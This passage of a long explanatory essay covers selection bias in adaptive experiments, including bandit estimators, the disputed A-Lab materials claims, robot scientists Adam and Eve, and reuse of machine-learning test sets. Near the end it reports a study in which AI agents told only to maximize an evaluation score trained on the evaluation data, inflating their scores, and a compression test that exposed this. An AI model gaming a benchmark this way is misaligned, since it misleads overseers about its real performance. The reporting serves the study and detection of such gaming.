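where *Y*ₜ is the result of trial *t* and *e*ₜ is the probability, given everything seen before, that the algorithm would choose A in that trial. A trial in which A had a 10% chance counts ten times as much when A is chosen, and contributes zero otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore A's true average, whatever the earlier results were.

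This cannot work for the example above, because A has no chance of getting the third trial after losing the first round. Suppose instead that the leader gets the third trial with probability 90% and the other option with probability 10%. The expected value of A's plain average is then 0.45. To apply the formula, the analyst averages A's first result, which was certain to be collected, with its weighted result from the third trial. The expected value of this estimate is exactly 0.5.

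Weighting increases the variance of the estimates. If A loses the first round, is then chosen for the third trial despite its 10% chance, and yields a reward of 1, that trial contributes 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate for A is then (0 + 10)/2 = 5, although its true average cannot exceed 1. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with 8 to 40 trials, the mean squared error of the weighted estimates was 2.4 to 4 times that of plain averages.

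A large sample does not necessarily fix this. Hadad and colleagues simulated a trial that splits the first half of its patients evenly between two equally good treatments, then gives the leading treatment to 90% of the rest. With a million patients, the weighted estimate was unbiased but did not follow a normal curve. A treatment's estimate was much more precise when it happened to lead at the halfway point than when it trailed. The overall distribution mixed these two cases, so the usual interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate was not reliable.

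Hadad and colleagues address this by giving less weight to the noisiest contributions. Because a contribution's variance is roughly proportional to 1/*e*ₜ, one simple choice is to multiply each contribution by √*e*ₜ and divide the total by the sum of these weights. Every trial then adds about the same amount of variance. In the three-trial example, the extreme estimate of 5 falls to 2.4. A little bias returns, since the expected estimate is now 0.47, but it disappears in large samples. They also use earlier results to predict each outcome, which reduces the variance further.

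In their simulations, intervals based on such weights had roughly the right coverage, whereas ordinary intervals around plain averages often missed the true value when the options were equal or nearly so. The method requires the algorithm to record its selection probabilities and keep them from falling too fast. It does not work for UCB1, whose choices are not random. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) tested a related weighted method in five simulated environments. For algorithms that kept every selection probability above a floor, 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time. For an algorithm whose floor shrank during the experiment, coverage was slightly too low in two environments.

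### Batches and simulated repetitions

If an experiment adapts only between batches, each batch is an ordinary randomized experiment with fixed probabilities. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) therefore compares the two options within each batch, divides each difference by its standard error, and combines the results. Comparing within batches also protects against drift, just as comparing patients within periods did in the medical example. However, each batch needs enough trials of both options, and a batch that gave most of its trials to one option can count as much as a balanced one, even though its comparison is less precise.

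An analyst could also use only the last batch, because nothing in it influenced the design, but this discards most of the data. *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) studies how to recover some of the information in the earlier batches while still treating the design as given.

An analyst who knows the algorithm can instead simulate it. Bibaut and Kallus describe a version that Wei and colleagues developed for the play-the-winner rule. The analyst simulates the whole experiment many times for every combination of possible success rates. The confidence set contains the combinations under which the observed result would not be unusual. This method doesn't rely on a normal curve, but the computation grows quickly with the number of options. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) fits a simulator to the data and allows for errors in the fit. It produces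 intervals for the average reward an adaptive algorithm would earn, and its guarantees don't require the algorithm to be stable.

### Intervals that hold at every moment

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance. A time-uniform confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An experimenter can therefore check the results after every trial and stop at any point without losing the guarantee.

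This also solves the problem of adaptive sampling. We can think of A's future results as a list written before the experiment began. The algorithm determines how far down the list the experimenter reads, but it cannot change the results on it. An interval that is valid at every length of the list is therefore valid wherever the experimenter stops.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. One simple construction allows an error probability of 0.05/(*n*(*n* + 1)) at the *n*th trial of an option, which adds up to 0.05 over all *n*. For results of 0 or 1, a standard bound then gives an interval of ±0.25 after 100 trials, compared with about ±0.10 for an ordinary interval around an average of 0.5. More refined constructions are narrower, but Hadad and colleagues still found them conservative and often wide. An analyst who wants to report on the best-looking option must also make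 the sequences for all options hold at once, for example by dividing the 5% error among them, which widens them further.

Confidence sequences work with UCB1 because they don't require known selection probabilities, but they do require a limit on how variable the results can be. Some of their extra width is unavoidable because they protect against the worst possible stopping rule. Bibaut and Kallus point out that a well-calibrated sequence is no wider than necessary if the experimenter stops as soon as it excludes zero, since that is the worst case for a false positive.

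### A fresh sample for the winner

The most direct correction is to measure the winner again and use only the new results, whose expected average is 0.5 in the example. The analyst does not need to know how the search worked. But if the experimenter retests several finalists and reports the best, the winner's curse returns on a smaller scale.

Fresh trials cost money, and a small fresh sample can give a worse estimate than the biased one it replaces. In the three-trial experiment, the average of the best-looking option has a mean squared error of 0.156. One fresh trial has a mean squared error of 0.25, since its result is always 0 or 1, while the average of two has 0.125. Nie and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Setting aside half of all samples for estimation throughout the search removed the bias, but with 8 to 40 trials the mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than for plain averages.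 They reduced both bias and error with another method, which models the chance that the algorithm would make the choices it made. To use it, the experimenter must know the algorithm and add random noise to its decisions.

### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

The winner's curse originally referred to auctions, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for a decision-maker with no rivals. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

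Their Bayesian solution is to combine the data with a prior that describes how the true values of such options are spread, and only then choose. This pulls extreme estimates toward the prior average, an effect called shrinkage, which is stronger when the data are noisier. For example, if every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the estimate after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One success in one trial gives 0.67 rather than 1, and nine successes in ten trials give 0.83 rather than 0.9. The option with nine successes now ranks first, so shrinkage can change the choice as well as the estimate.

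Shrinkage removes the winner's curse if the prior matches the population the options came from and the noise model is right. Each adjusted estimate is then the expected true value given all the data. This holds for whichever option wins, because the choice depends only on those data. Adaptive sampling needs no separate correction either, for the reason raised in the dispute over the Michigan urn.

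Simulating the three-trial experiment many times can confirm this. Each run draws new success rates for A and B uniformly between 0 and 1, then picks the option with the higher adjusted estimate at the end. The chosen option's plain average is 0.708 in expectation, while its true success rate and its adjusted estimate are both 0.611 in expectation, so the adjustment removes the curse.

If both success rates are always 0.5, the uniform prior is wrong because it implies that the options differ far more than they do. The adjusted estimate of the chosen option is then 0.594 in expectation, which is closer to the truth than the plain average of 0.6875 but still has half of the overstatement. With many options, an analyst can estimate their true spread from the data. If their averages differ no more than noise alone would produce, the estimates should shrink almost all the way to the common average.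 With two options and three trials, the data contain almost no information about that spread, so the result depends on the prior.

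## An autonomous laboratory that stopped at the first success

In the bandit example, the experimenter could read each payout without error. A laboratory that makes new compounds must first work out what each experiment produced. If software does this, its mistakes can affect which experiments are run next and can also end the search.

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists disputed what the powders were and whether any were new. In January 2026 the team corrected the count to 36 and explained that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software.

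### From target to recipe to reading

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. They looked for compounds that were calculated to be stable or nearly stable but had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a standard collection of known structures. Removing compositions that appeared in two other collections of known materials left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the team chose those with readily available starting powders.

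For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes. It drew on 33,343 published procedures, on the assumption that similar materials can be made from similar ingredients. A second model predicted the temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks, so a powder of several compounds produces several overlapping patterns.

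Two programs analyzed the patterns. The first, a neural network, identified the compounds in the sample. The laboratory had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from the calculated structures. The network made each identification 100 times, with a random half of its connections switched off each time, and the most frequent answer was used. The second program used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the details of a proposed crystal structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. This estimated how much of each compound the sample contained.

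If the target made up more than half of a sample, the A-Lab counted it as a success and stopped working on it. Otherwise, an optimizer, in this case an active-learning algorithm, chose further experiments until the target passed that threshold or no untried recipes remained. It retried the failed ingredients at a temperature 300 °C lower to identify the intermediate compounds that formed. It then looked for ingredients that would avoid intermediates with little energy left to drive the final reaction. It also recorded every reaction it observed between two substances, so it could skip recipes whose outcome it could predict.

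Szymanski and colleagues describe one such search, for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. Four recipes from the literature model produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C all four produced the same two intermediates, which had little energy left to form the target. The algorithm tried two more combinations of ingredients, one of which reacted through a different intermediate with almost ten times as much energy left. At 1,000 °C this combination gave a sample that was 75% target, and the search stopped. The procedure did not require remaking the successful sample or checking it with a different instrument.

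### The critique and the correction

The original paper reported success for 41 of 58 targets, or 71%. The team knew of no earlier reports of synthesis for 52 of the 58. Staff made two more targets by hand, reheating failed samples at a higher temperature or after regrinding them, which brought the total to 43.

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media, as Chemistry World (2024) reported. Palgrave then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to examine all 43 compounds. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of them was new. They set aside seven that the A-Lab team had classed as partial successes, because the target made up less than half of the sample. Of the other 36, which are not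 the same 36 as in the later correction, 35 had at least one of four problems:

- For 24 compounds, the prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the order existed.
- For 18, the calculated pattern matched the measured one so poorly that it could not support the identification.
- For eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
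- Three were correctly identified, but other chemists had already reported them.

The most common problem concerns how atoms share places in a crystal. In the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel each have their own sites. In known mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, the two metals occupy the same sites at random. The ordered form should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The spacing between atoms also matched a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. Leeman and colleagues therefore concluded that the sample was this mixture, which chemists had studied for years.

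X-ray diffraction cannot always distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Five of the claimed successes were lead antimony oxides in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. In three of the five, the other metal scatters X-rays so similarly to antimony that the ordered and disordered forms would look almost the same. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

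Only the calcium iron phosphate from the example above, out of the 36, had none of the four problems. Even that compound turned out to exist in nature. Another team described it as a new mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper published after the A-Lab team had submitted theirs.

Leeman and colleagues also criticized the A-Lab for checking only whether the target could explain the measured pattern. A claim to have made a new material also requires evidence that known materials cannot explain the pattern. Their own analysis was limited because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not claim that their alternative fits were definitive.

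Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Ceder accepted that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers had assessed this work. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive because known compounds could have produced similar patterns. They removed one more target because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

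| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Successes | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Successes from literature-based recipes | 35 | 30 |
| Recipes that produced the target | 130 of 355 (37%) | 30% of 353 |

The correction largely ended the dispute over novelty. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. The two sides still differ on what counts as making a target. The paper counts a disordered version as a success if it has the predicted composition and the same basic crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues had called this changing the prediction to match the result. Their objection is strong if the experiments are meant to test the database, which predicted an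 ordered crystal, but it matters less if the aim is to find which recipes produce a given composition.

The two groups also disagree about how many identifications are sound. Szymanski and colleagues say that in each of the 36 successes, the X-ray pattern can be fitted well only if the target is included. Leeman and colleagues thought that known compounds, or mixtures of them, often explained the patterns better. Their critique came out before the reanalysis, so some of their objections may no longer apply. But both analyses rely on the same X-ray scans, and neither adds an independent measurement of what the samples contained.

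### What stopping at the first success does to errors

Suppose, for illustration, that a target never forms, that the software wrongly reports it in 2% of samples, and that these errors are independent. If the laboratory tries six recipes, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. With 20 recipes, it is about 33%. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes on 57 targets, an average of about six per target.

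The rule also makes false successes harder to correct than misses. If the software misses a target that is present, the search continues and a later recipe may reveal it, but if it reports a target that is absent, the search ends and the error remains. The risk of a false success is greatest for targets that cannot be made at all. An easy target may need only one or two recipes, while an impossible one can go through the whole list, and each recipe gives the software another chance to report a success by mistake.

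If errors are independent, the laboratory can guard against false successes by making the successful sample again and accepting the result only if the second reading agrees. Each recipe then has a 0.04% chance of producing a false success, and six recipes have a 0.24% chance. This requires only one extra experiment per apparent success. Stopping early can be sound, because some measures of evidence, such as e-values, stay valid whenever the search stops.

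The 11% figure shows a weakness of the rule, but it probably does not explain what went wrong at the A-Lab. Of the 36 confirmed successes, 30 came from the literature-based recipes and six from active learning. The team used one temperature for all of a target's literature-based recipes so that the samples could share a furnace. The results of up to five recipes could then arrive together, with no decision to stop in between. Accepting any success among five would still raise the false-positive rate, to 9.6% in the illustration, but the increase comes from making several attempts rather than from stopping.

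The number of successful recipes also suggests that random misreadings were not the main problem. At a 2% error rate, 353 samples would produce about seven false readings. The original paper counted 130 successful recipes. The corrected paper, with five targets removed or reclassified, counts about 106 for 36 targets. If those five targets account for the whole drop of about 24, the software had reported each of them in about five recipes on average. Independent errors would rarely recur so often for the same target.

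Systematic measurement error would produce such repetition. If a recipe yields a known disordered compound and the software misidentifies it as the ordered target, the software will probably make the same mistake with a second sample. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products had identical diffraction patterns. The laboratory had made variants of one compound by substituting elements within the same structure, and the software had treated the variants as different compounds.

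In the extreme case, the error depends only on the target, so the laboratory misreads all six recipes or none. The chance of a false success then stays at 2% however many recipes the laboratory tries, but making the sample again would not reveal the error.

The refinement software was another possible source of systematic error. According to Szymanski and colleagues, it learned by trial and error to reduce the mismatch between calculated and measured patterns. It trained on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, and the team tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. It estimated the proportions in those mixtures well, but many A-Lab samples were harder to interpret. A small mismatch is also weak evidence that a structure is right. As Leeman and colleagues pointed out, a less symmetrical structure has more adjustable parameters, so it can fit better without being correct.

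To remedy these errors, the laboratory could include disordered structures among the possible answers and measure the samples in another way. Elemental analysis can show whether a sample contains the right proportions of each element, although it gives only an average if the sample is a mixture. The corrected paper recommends adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

The laboratory has since become faster, and by mid-2026 it was working at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The team was also installing a furnace system to follow reactions as they happen. Earlier equipment showed only the ingredients and the final product.

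### Adam, Eve and their successor

An older line of automated laboratories put more effort into checking results. One of them, Adam, began operating at the end of 2005 and studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but did not know which genes encoded them. Adam used a computer model of yeast metabolism and databases of genes from other organisms to propose candidate genes, then designed and ran experiments to test them.

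For each candidate, Adam grew yeast that lacked the gene and ordinary yeast, each with and without a nutrient that should matter if the hypothesis was right. A strain that lacks a gene may grow poorly for many reasons, and a nutrient may help any strain. Comparing all four groups isolates the nutrient's additional effect on the strain without the gene.

Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that each comparison used multiple replicates. Adam arranged them on the plates in a Latin square, so that each treatment appeared once in every row and once in every column. This layout spreads any disturbance, such as faster drying along one edge, equally over all treatments, much as grouping patients into blocks does in a medical trial.

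Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. The researchers then verified three of these conclusions with manual experiments and found evidence for six more in the literature. The manual experiments were a stronger check than the A-Lab's reanalysis because they produced new data.

Adam also reached one conclusion that the researchers consider incorrect. Experiments with 11 nutrients supported its hypothesis that the gene YIL033C encodes an enzyme called a glutaminase. But the gene is known to encode part of a different protein, which regulates metabolism and could also explain how the yeast grew. Adam's model did not include this type of regulation, so that explanation was never among its hypotheses. More replicates would not have corrected the error. The A-Lab had a similar gap, since the Materials Project contains no disordered structures of the kind that Leeman and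 colleagues identified. Adam's researchers note that YIL033C may have both functions, so Adam's conclusion could still be partly right.

Adam's successor, Eve, was built to search for drugs. Its most significant discovery, which its makers describe in *Genesis* (2024), was that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient of toothpaste, inhibits an enzyme in malaria parasites, including a drug-resistant form of it.

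In 2026 researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reported a system that adds large language models to Eve. Automated equipment grows yeast and measures the small molecules in the cultures. According to the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the system identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its understanding. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026) describes how the models work within logical rules, fixed vocabularies and limits on what the laboratory can do. These constraints may improve the hypotheses and so raise the prior, but they do not reduce the false-positive rate of the laboratory tests, which depends on replicates, controls and the accuracy of the instruments.

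### Repeatability within and between laboratories

In measurement science, repeatability is the agreement between results when the same people repeat a procedure with the same equipment in the same place. Reproducibility is the agreement when the people, equipment or place change. Robots should help with repeatability because they perform each step the same way and record what they did. They help less with reproducibility if the laboratories have different instruments or materials.

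One of the largest tests of published findings by an automated laboratory used Eve. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used software to search 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extract about 35,925 statements that a drug changed the activity of a gene. They chose 74 of medical interest and tested them in two types of breast cancer cell. Two teams did the experiments in the same laboratory, months apart, with closely related procedures. Eve did not choose the experiments, so earlier results did not affect which ones were run next.

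The researchers called 43 of the 74 statements repeatable. Their standard was lenient, because a statement qualified if one team found a significant change in one cell type, in either direction. With two teams and two cell types, a drug that had no effect could have up to four chances to pass. If all four tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, it would pass 19% of the time, and about 14 of 74 such statements would qualify by chance. The actual total was about three times that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain most of them.

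Agreement with the literature was weaker. The researchers reported significant evidence for 22 statements, in either the original cell type or a different one. About a dozen others showed a significant change in the direction opposite to the published one. Resveratrol, a plant compound, lowered the activity of the gene PTEN in both cell types, whereas the original paper reported an increase. If a drug has no effect, a chance result is equally likely to go either way, so 22 matches against about 12 reversals is only modest evidence for the published claims as a group. Some reversals may be real, since cells of the same type can change over time and behave differently in different laboratories.

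The two teams' results are the most direct evidence about repeatability within the laboratory. Only two of the 43 statements were significant for both teams. One was that the cancer drug vorinostat lowers the activity of the gene CCND1, which both teams found in both cell types. The other was about the drug etoposide and the gene p53, where both teams found a decrease although the literature reported an increase. With few replicates, a test can easily miss a real effect, so the low overlap does not mean that the teams contradicted each other on the other 41 statements. Even when only one team's result is significant, the two results may differ only slightly. Comparing the teams' effect sizes would measure repeatability better.

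Comparison with earlier work in other laboratories was also limited. Of the 43 statements, 19 came from papers that had used one of Eve's two cell types, and Eve reproduced six of these in the same cell type and the same direction. Roper and colleagues caution that failure to reproduce a result does not show that it was wrong. The original procedure may have differed, or Eve's result may be wrong.

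Testing the 74 statements took about 18 months. The researchers estimated that testing the rest would take five years and cost about $10 million, or $278 per statement. A manual project that repeated the main results of cancer papers had cost $52,574 per completed paper, although each paper required more work than a single statement.

The A-Lab's published reliability figures describe how well its equipment ran. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average exception rate of 3.9%, mostly from mechanical problems such as a robot arm failing to pick up an object. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of samples. But a laboratory can run without interruption and still get a different powder from the same recipe, or misread the same powder every time.

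None of these projects measured agreement between two automated laboratories. To measure it, researchers could send both laboratories the same ingredients and instructions, have each make several samples, and exchange some of the samples for measurement. Differences between samples from one laboratory would show how repeatable its process is. If the laboratories disagreed about the same sample, the problem would be in the measurement. If they agreed on each sample but had made different products, the problem would be in the synthesis. Two laboratories with the same software could make the same errors, so at least some samples would need a different kind of analysis.

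## Test sets reused by people and by self-improving agents

Machine-learning researchers usually check a new model by scoring it on a fixed set of test cases, and they often keep the same cases for years. This reuse is a problem because they see each score before they design the next model.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a true accuracy of 50%. If its designer never saw the test set, the model's score on 4,000 questions will fall within about 1.6 percentage points of 50% in 95% of cases. This calculation assumes that the model would have been the same whichever 4,000 questions the set contained. That assumption fails once the designer has seen scores on the set, because other questions would have produced other scores and led the designer to build a different model. The final version's score can therefore be too high even if the designer tests it only once.

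### Why counting tests is not enough

The standard remedy for running many tests is to count them and demand stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Because large chance deviations are very rare, the margin of error grows slowly with the number of tests. For *k* submissions and *n* test cases, it scales as √(log *k* / *n*). If someone fixed 1,001 submissions in advance and scored them on 4,000 questions, all the scores would be within 3.6 points of their true values with 95% confidence.

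*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that defeats this correction. The attack targets competitions like those on Kaggle, where contestants submit answers to test questions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers, and about half score above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those lists and, for each question, submits the answer most of them gave.

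Each of the kept lists is right about 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. But a majority vote of 500 such lists adds up their small advantages and scores about 61% on average. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 test questions, and the combined list did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

The attacker made 1,001 submissions, and the last score was 11 points too high, three times the margin the correction allows. The correction fails because it accounts only for the tests that took place. The last list depended on which of the first 1,000 scored above 50%, so it could have been any of up to 2^1000 lists, one for each pattern of results. A margin that covered all of them would be about 30 points.

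An analyst can make the same mistake without meaning any harm. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training cases and a separate holdout set of 10,000 more. Each case has 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label to be predicted. The analyst keeps only attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets and 50% on fresh data. The holdout set could no longer give a fair test of the classifier because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes, even though checking them this way looks like good practice.

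### Limiting what the search can learn

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which the analyst can access only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst may use the training set freely. To check a result, such as a classifier's accuracy, the analyst sends it to Thresholdout, which computes it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two values differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training-set value, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout value with noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

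The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member. It ensures that changing one record would barely change the probability of any answer. An analyst who sees only such answers cannot fit a classifier closely to individual records. The protection weakens gradually with each question, even when earlier answers shape later questions. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of questions that reveal a large difference grows more slowly than the square of the set's size.

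Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, prevented the overfitting in the simulation with meaningless attributes. When 20 of the attributes had a weak real relationship with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs used less noise than the mathematical guarantee requires, so they show that the method can work in practice but do not test the guarantee.

Another approach is to count how much the analyst could have learned from the test set. Dwork's group, which had begun the formal study of the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), showed that this works for any kind of analysis. If everything the analyst has learned from the test set fits into *b* bits, it can have led to at most 2^*b* different next candidates, and a correction for 2^*b* tests covers them all. The attacker's 1,000 above-or-below results amount to 1,000 bits,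 which gives a margin of 30 points on 4,000 questions. With 20 bits, the margin would be 4.7 points.

Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, the Ladder, limits the number of bits needed to describe the scores it shows a contestant. If a submission beats the contestant's best score so far by a set step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise, it shows the old score again. With a step of one point, there can be only about 100 improvements, however many submissions the contestant makes. A list of when the improvements came and what the new scores were describes the whole history.

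This limits the worst error to roughly (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the attack produces an error that grows as √(*k*/*n*). No leaderboard can limit the worst error to less than about √(log *k* / *n*). Blum and Hardt also designed a version that has no step to choose and requires an improvement of about one standard error. When they attacked it with random lists, each new record made the next one less likely, so the attacker learned little. The final score was no more inflated than the best of *k* random lists would be.

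They then used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real Kaggle contest, and the rankings hardly changed. Contestants had not overfitted that leaderboard much, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm in such a contest.

Both methods leave some questions unanswered, and to some extent they have to. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) considers an algorithm that must answer every question about a population from *n* data points, when each question may depend on earlier answers. That paper and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) established that no efficient algorithm can stay accurate for many more than *n*² such questions. The proofs rest on a standard cryptographic assumption, and they concern a questioner who already knows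 the population and sets out to mislead the algorithm. Some algorithms can answer exponentially many questions, but they are too slow to be practical. The Ladder avoids the limit by tracking only the best score, and Thresholdout avoids it by giving corrections only until its budget runs out.

### What happened to real benchmarks

This theory suggested that reuse should have made the best-known machine learning benchmarks unreliable. One of them is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had spent years comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images and building on whichever scored best.

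Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images.

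These drops are more likely to have come from the new images being slightly harder, despite the effort to match them, than from overfitting. The classifiers that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and their lead did not shrink. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old test images, later classifiers should have lost much of their advantage on the new ones.

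Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison, because its public leaderboard and final ranking normally use two parts of the same test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although contestants could see their public scores throughout.

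One reason, which Blum and Hardt had already suggested, is that analysts who look only at whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if the leaderboard shows them exact scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews several others. Competing models often make nearly the same predictions, so a thousand submissions may contain far fewer than a thousand distinct candidates. Tests with many categories are also harder to exploit by guessing.

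None of this makes small test sets safe, as Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops showed with only 16 evaluation questions.

### Strategies short enough to write in a line

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful machine-learning strategies are simple. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but usually ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. If an expert could rebuild the model from a few words, the model can contain little information about the test set.

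This is hard to test with people, who cannot forget what they have seen. It is easier with AI agents, because a new copy of an agent has no information about an earlier run except what its prompt contains. Bertran and colleagues used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census data. The evaluation sets ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 cases, except in language modelling, which used five million tokens (words or parts of words).

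One agent, the explorer, tried up to several hundred versions of a training program and saw the score of each on the evaluation set. Whenever it set a new record, a second agent summarized the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, then had to build the model from the summary and the training data, without access to the evaluation set or the explorer's program. One summary for an image classifier gave the network's layers, learning rate and batch size, and specified no data augmentation.

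The explorers set 41 records. For 38 of them, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it at either summary length. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On six tasks, Bertran and colleagues also gave reproducers an empty summary, and those reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt.

The 5% standard is loose, however. With an empty summary, reproducers reached 91.1% accuracy on sentence sentiment and 79.2% on predicting income. The best models in a later experiment on the same tasks reached 94.3% and 81.9%. Both gaps are under 5%, so a reproducer could probably have passed on these two tasks without any summary.

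One language-modelling run is more convincing. The explorer's program had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults, and Bertran and colleagues shortened its summary step by step from 64 tokens to 4. Reproducers did as well as the explorer with summaries as short as 16 tokens. At 8 tokens, when the summary no longer included the batch size and two details of the network, they did much worse.

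The formal guarantee is also weaker than one might expect from a limit of 32 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry about 500 bits, which gives a margin of 19 points on 5,000 evaluation cases. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, since it treats every string of tokens as equally likely although the summaries use a small technical vocabulary. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

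### One bit per attempt

In their second test, the explorer learned after each attempt only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. This is stricter than the original Ladder, which also shows a rounded score after each improvement. On all eight tasks, with three runs per task, explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better. The full scores apparently gave the explorers little extra useful information.

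Here the guarantee covers the explorer's own model. Each run allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 cases, correcting for 14 million tests gives a margin of 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for the first attempt alone. A more precise calculation for accuracy scores reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. Evaluation and held-out scores actually differed by 0 to 1.9 points. In some runs, the margins were narrow enough to prove that later models were better than earlier ones.

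Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers that their only goal was to maximize the evaluation score and let them open the evaluation data. On several tasks they also made the evaluation set smaller or added wrong labels to reward memorizing it. The agents soon began to train on the evaluation data. At 38 of 102 records, the evaluation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

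Reproducers with 128-token summaries fell more than 5% short of the explorer on all 38 of those results. They also fell short on 6 of the other 64 records, so treating a failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting would have detected all the overfitted results, with those 6 as false alarms.

This is good evidence that compression can expose an agent that trains on the test data, which is closer to gaming than to ordinary selection among noisy results. The reproducers had no evaluation data to train on and were instructed to ignore any part of a strategy that used it, so they had almost no way to match the inflated scores. The result is weaker evidence about the slow overfitting that theorists feared, in which an agent sees only scores. A one-point gain from luck would pass the 5% standard undetected.

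### An error budget for every possible history

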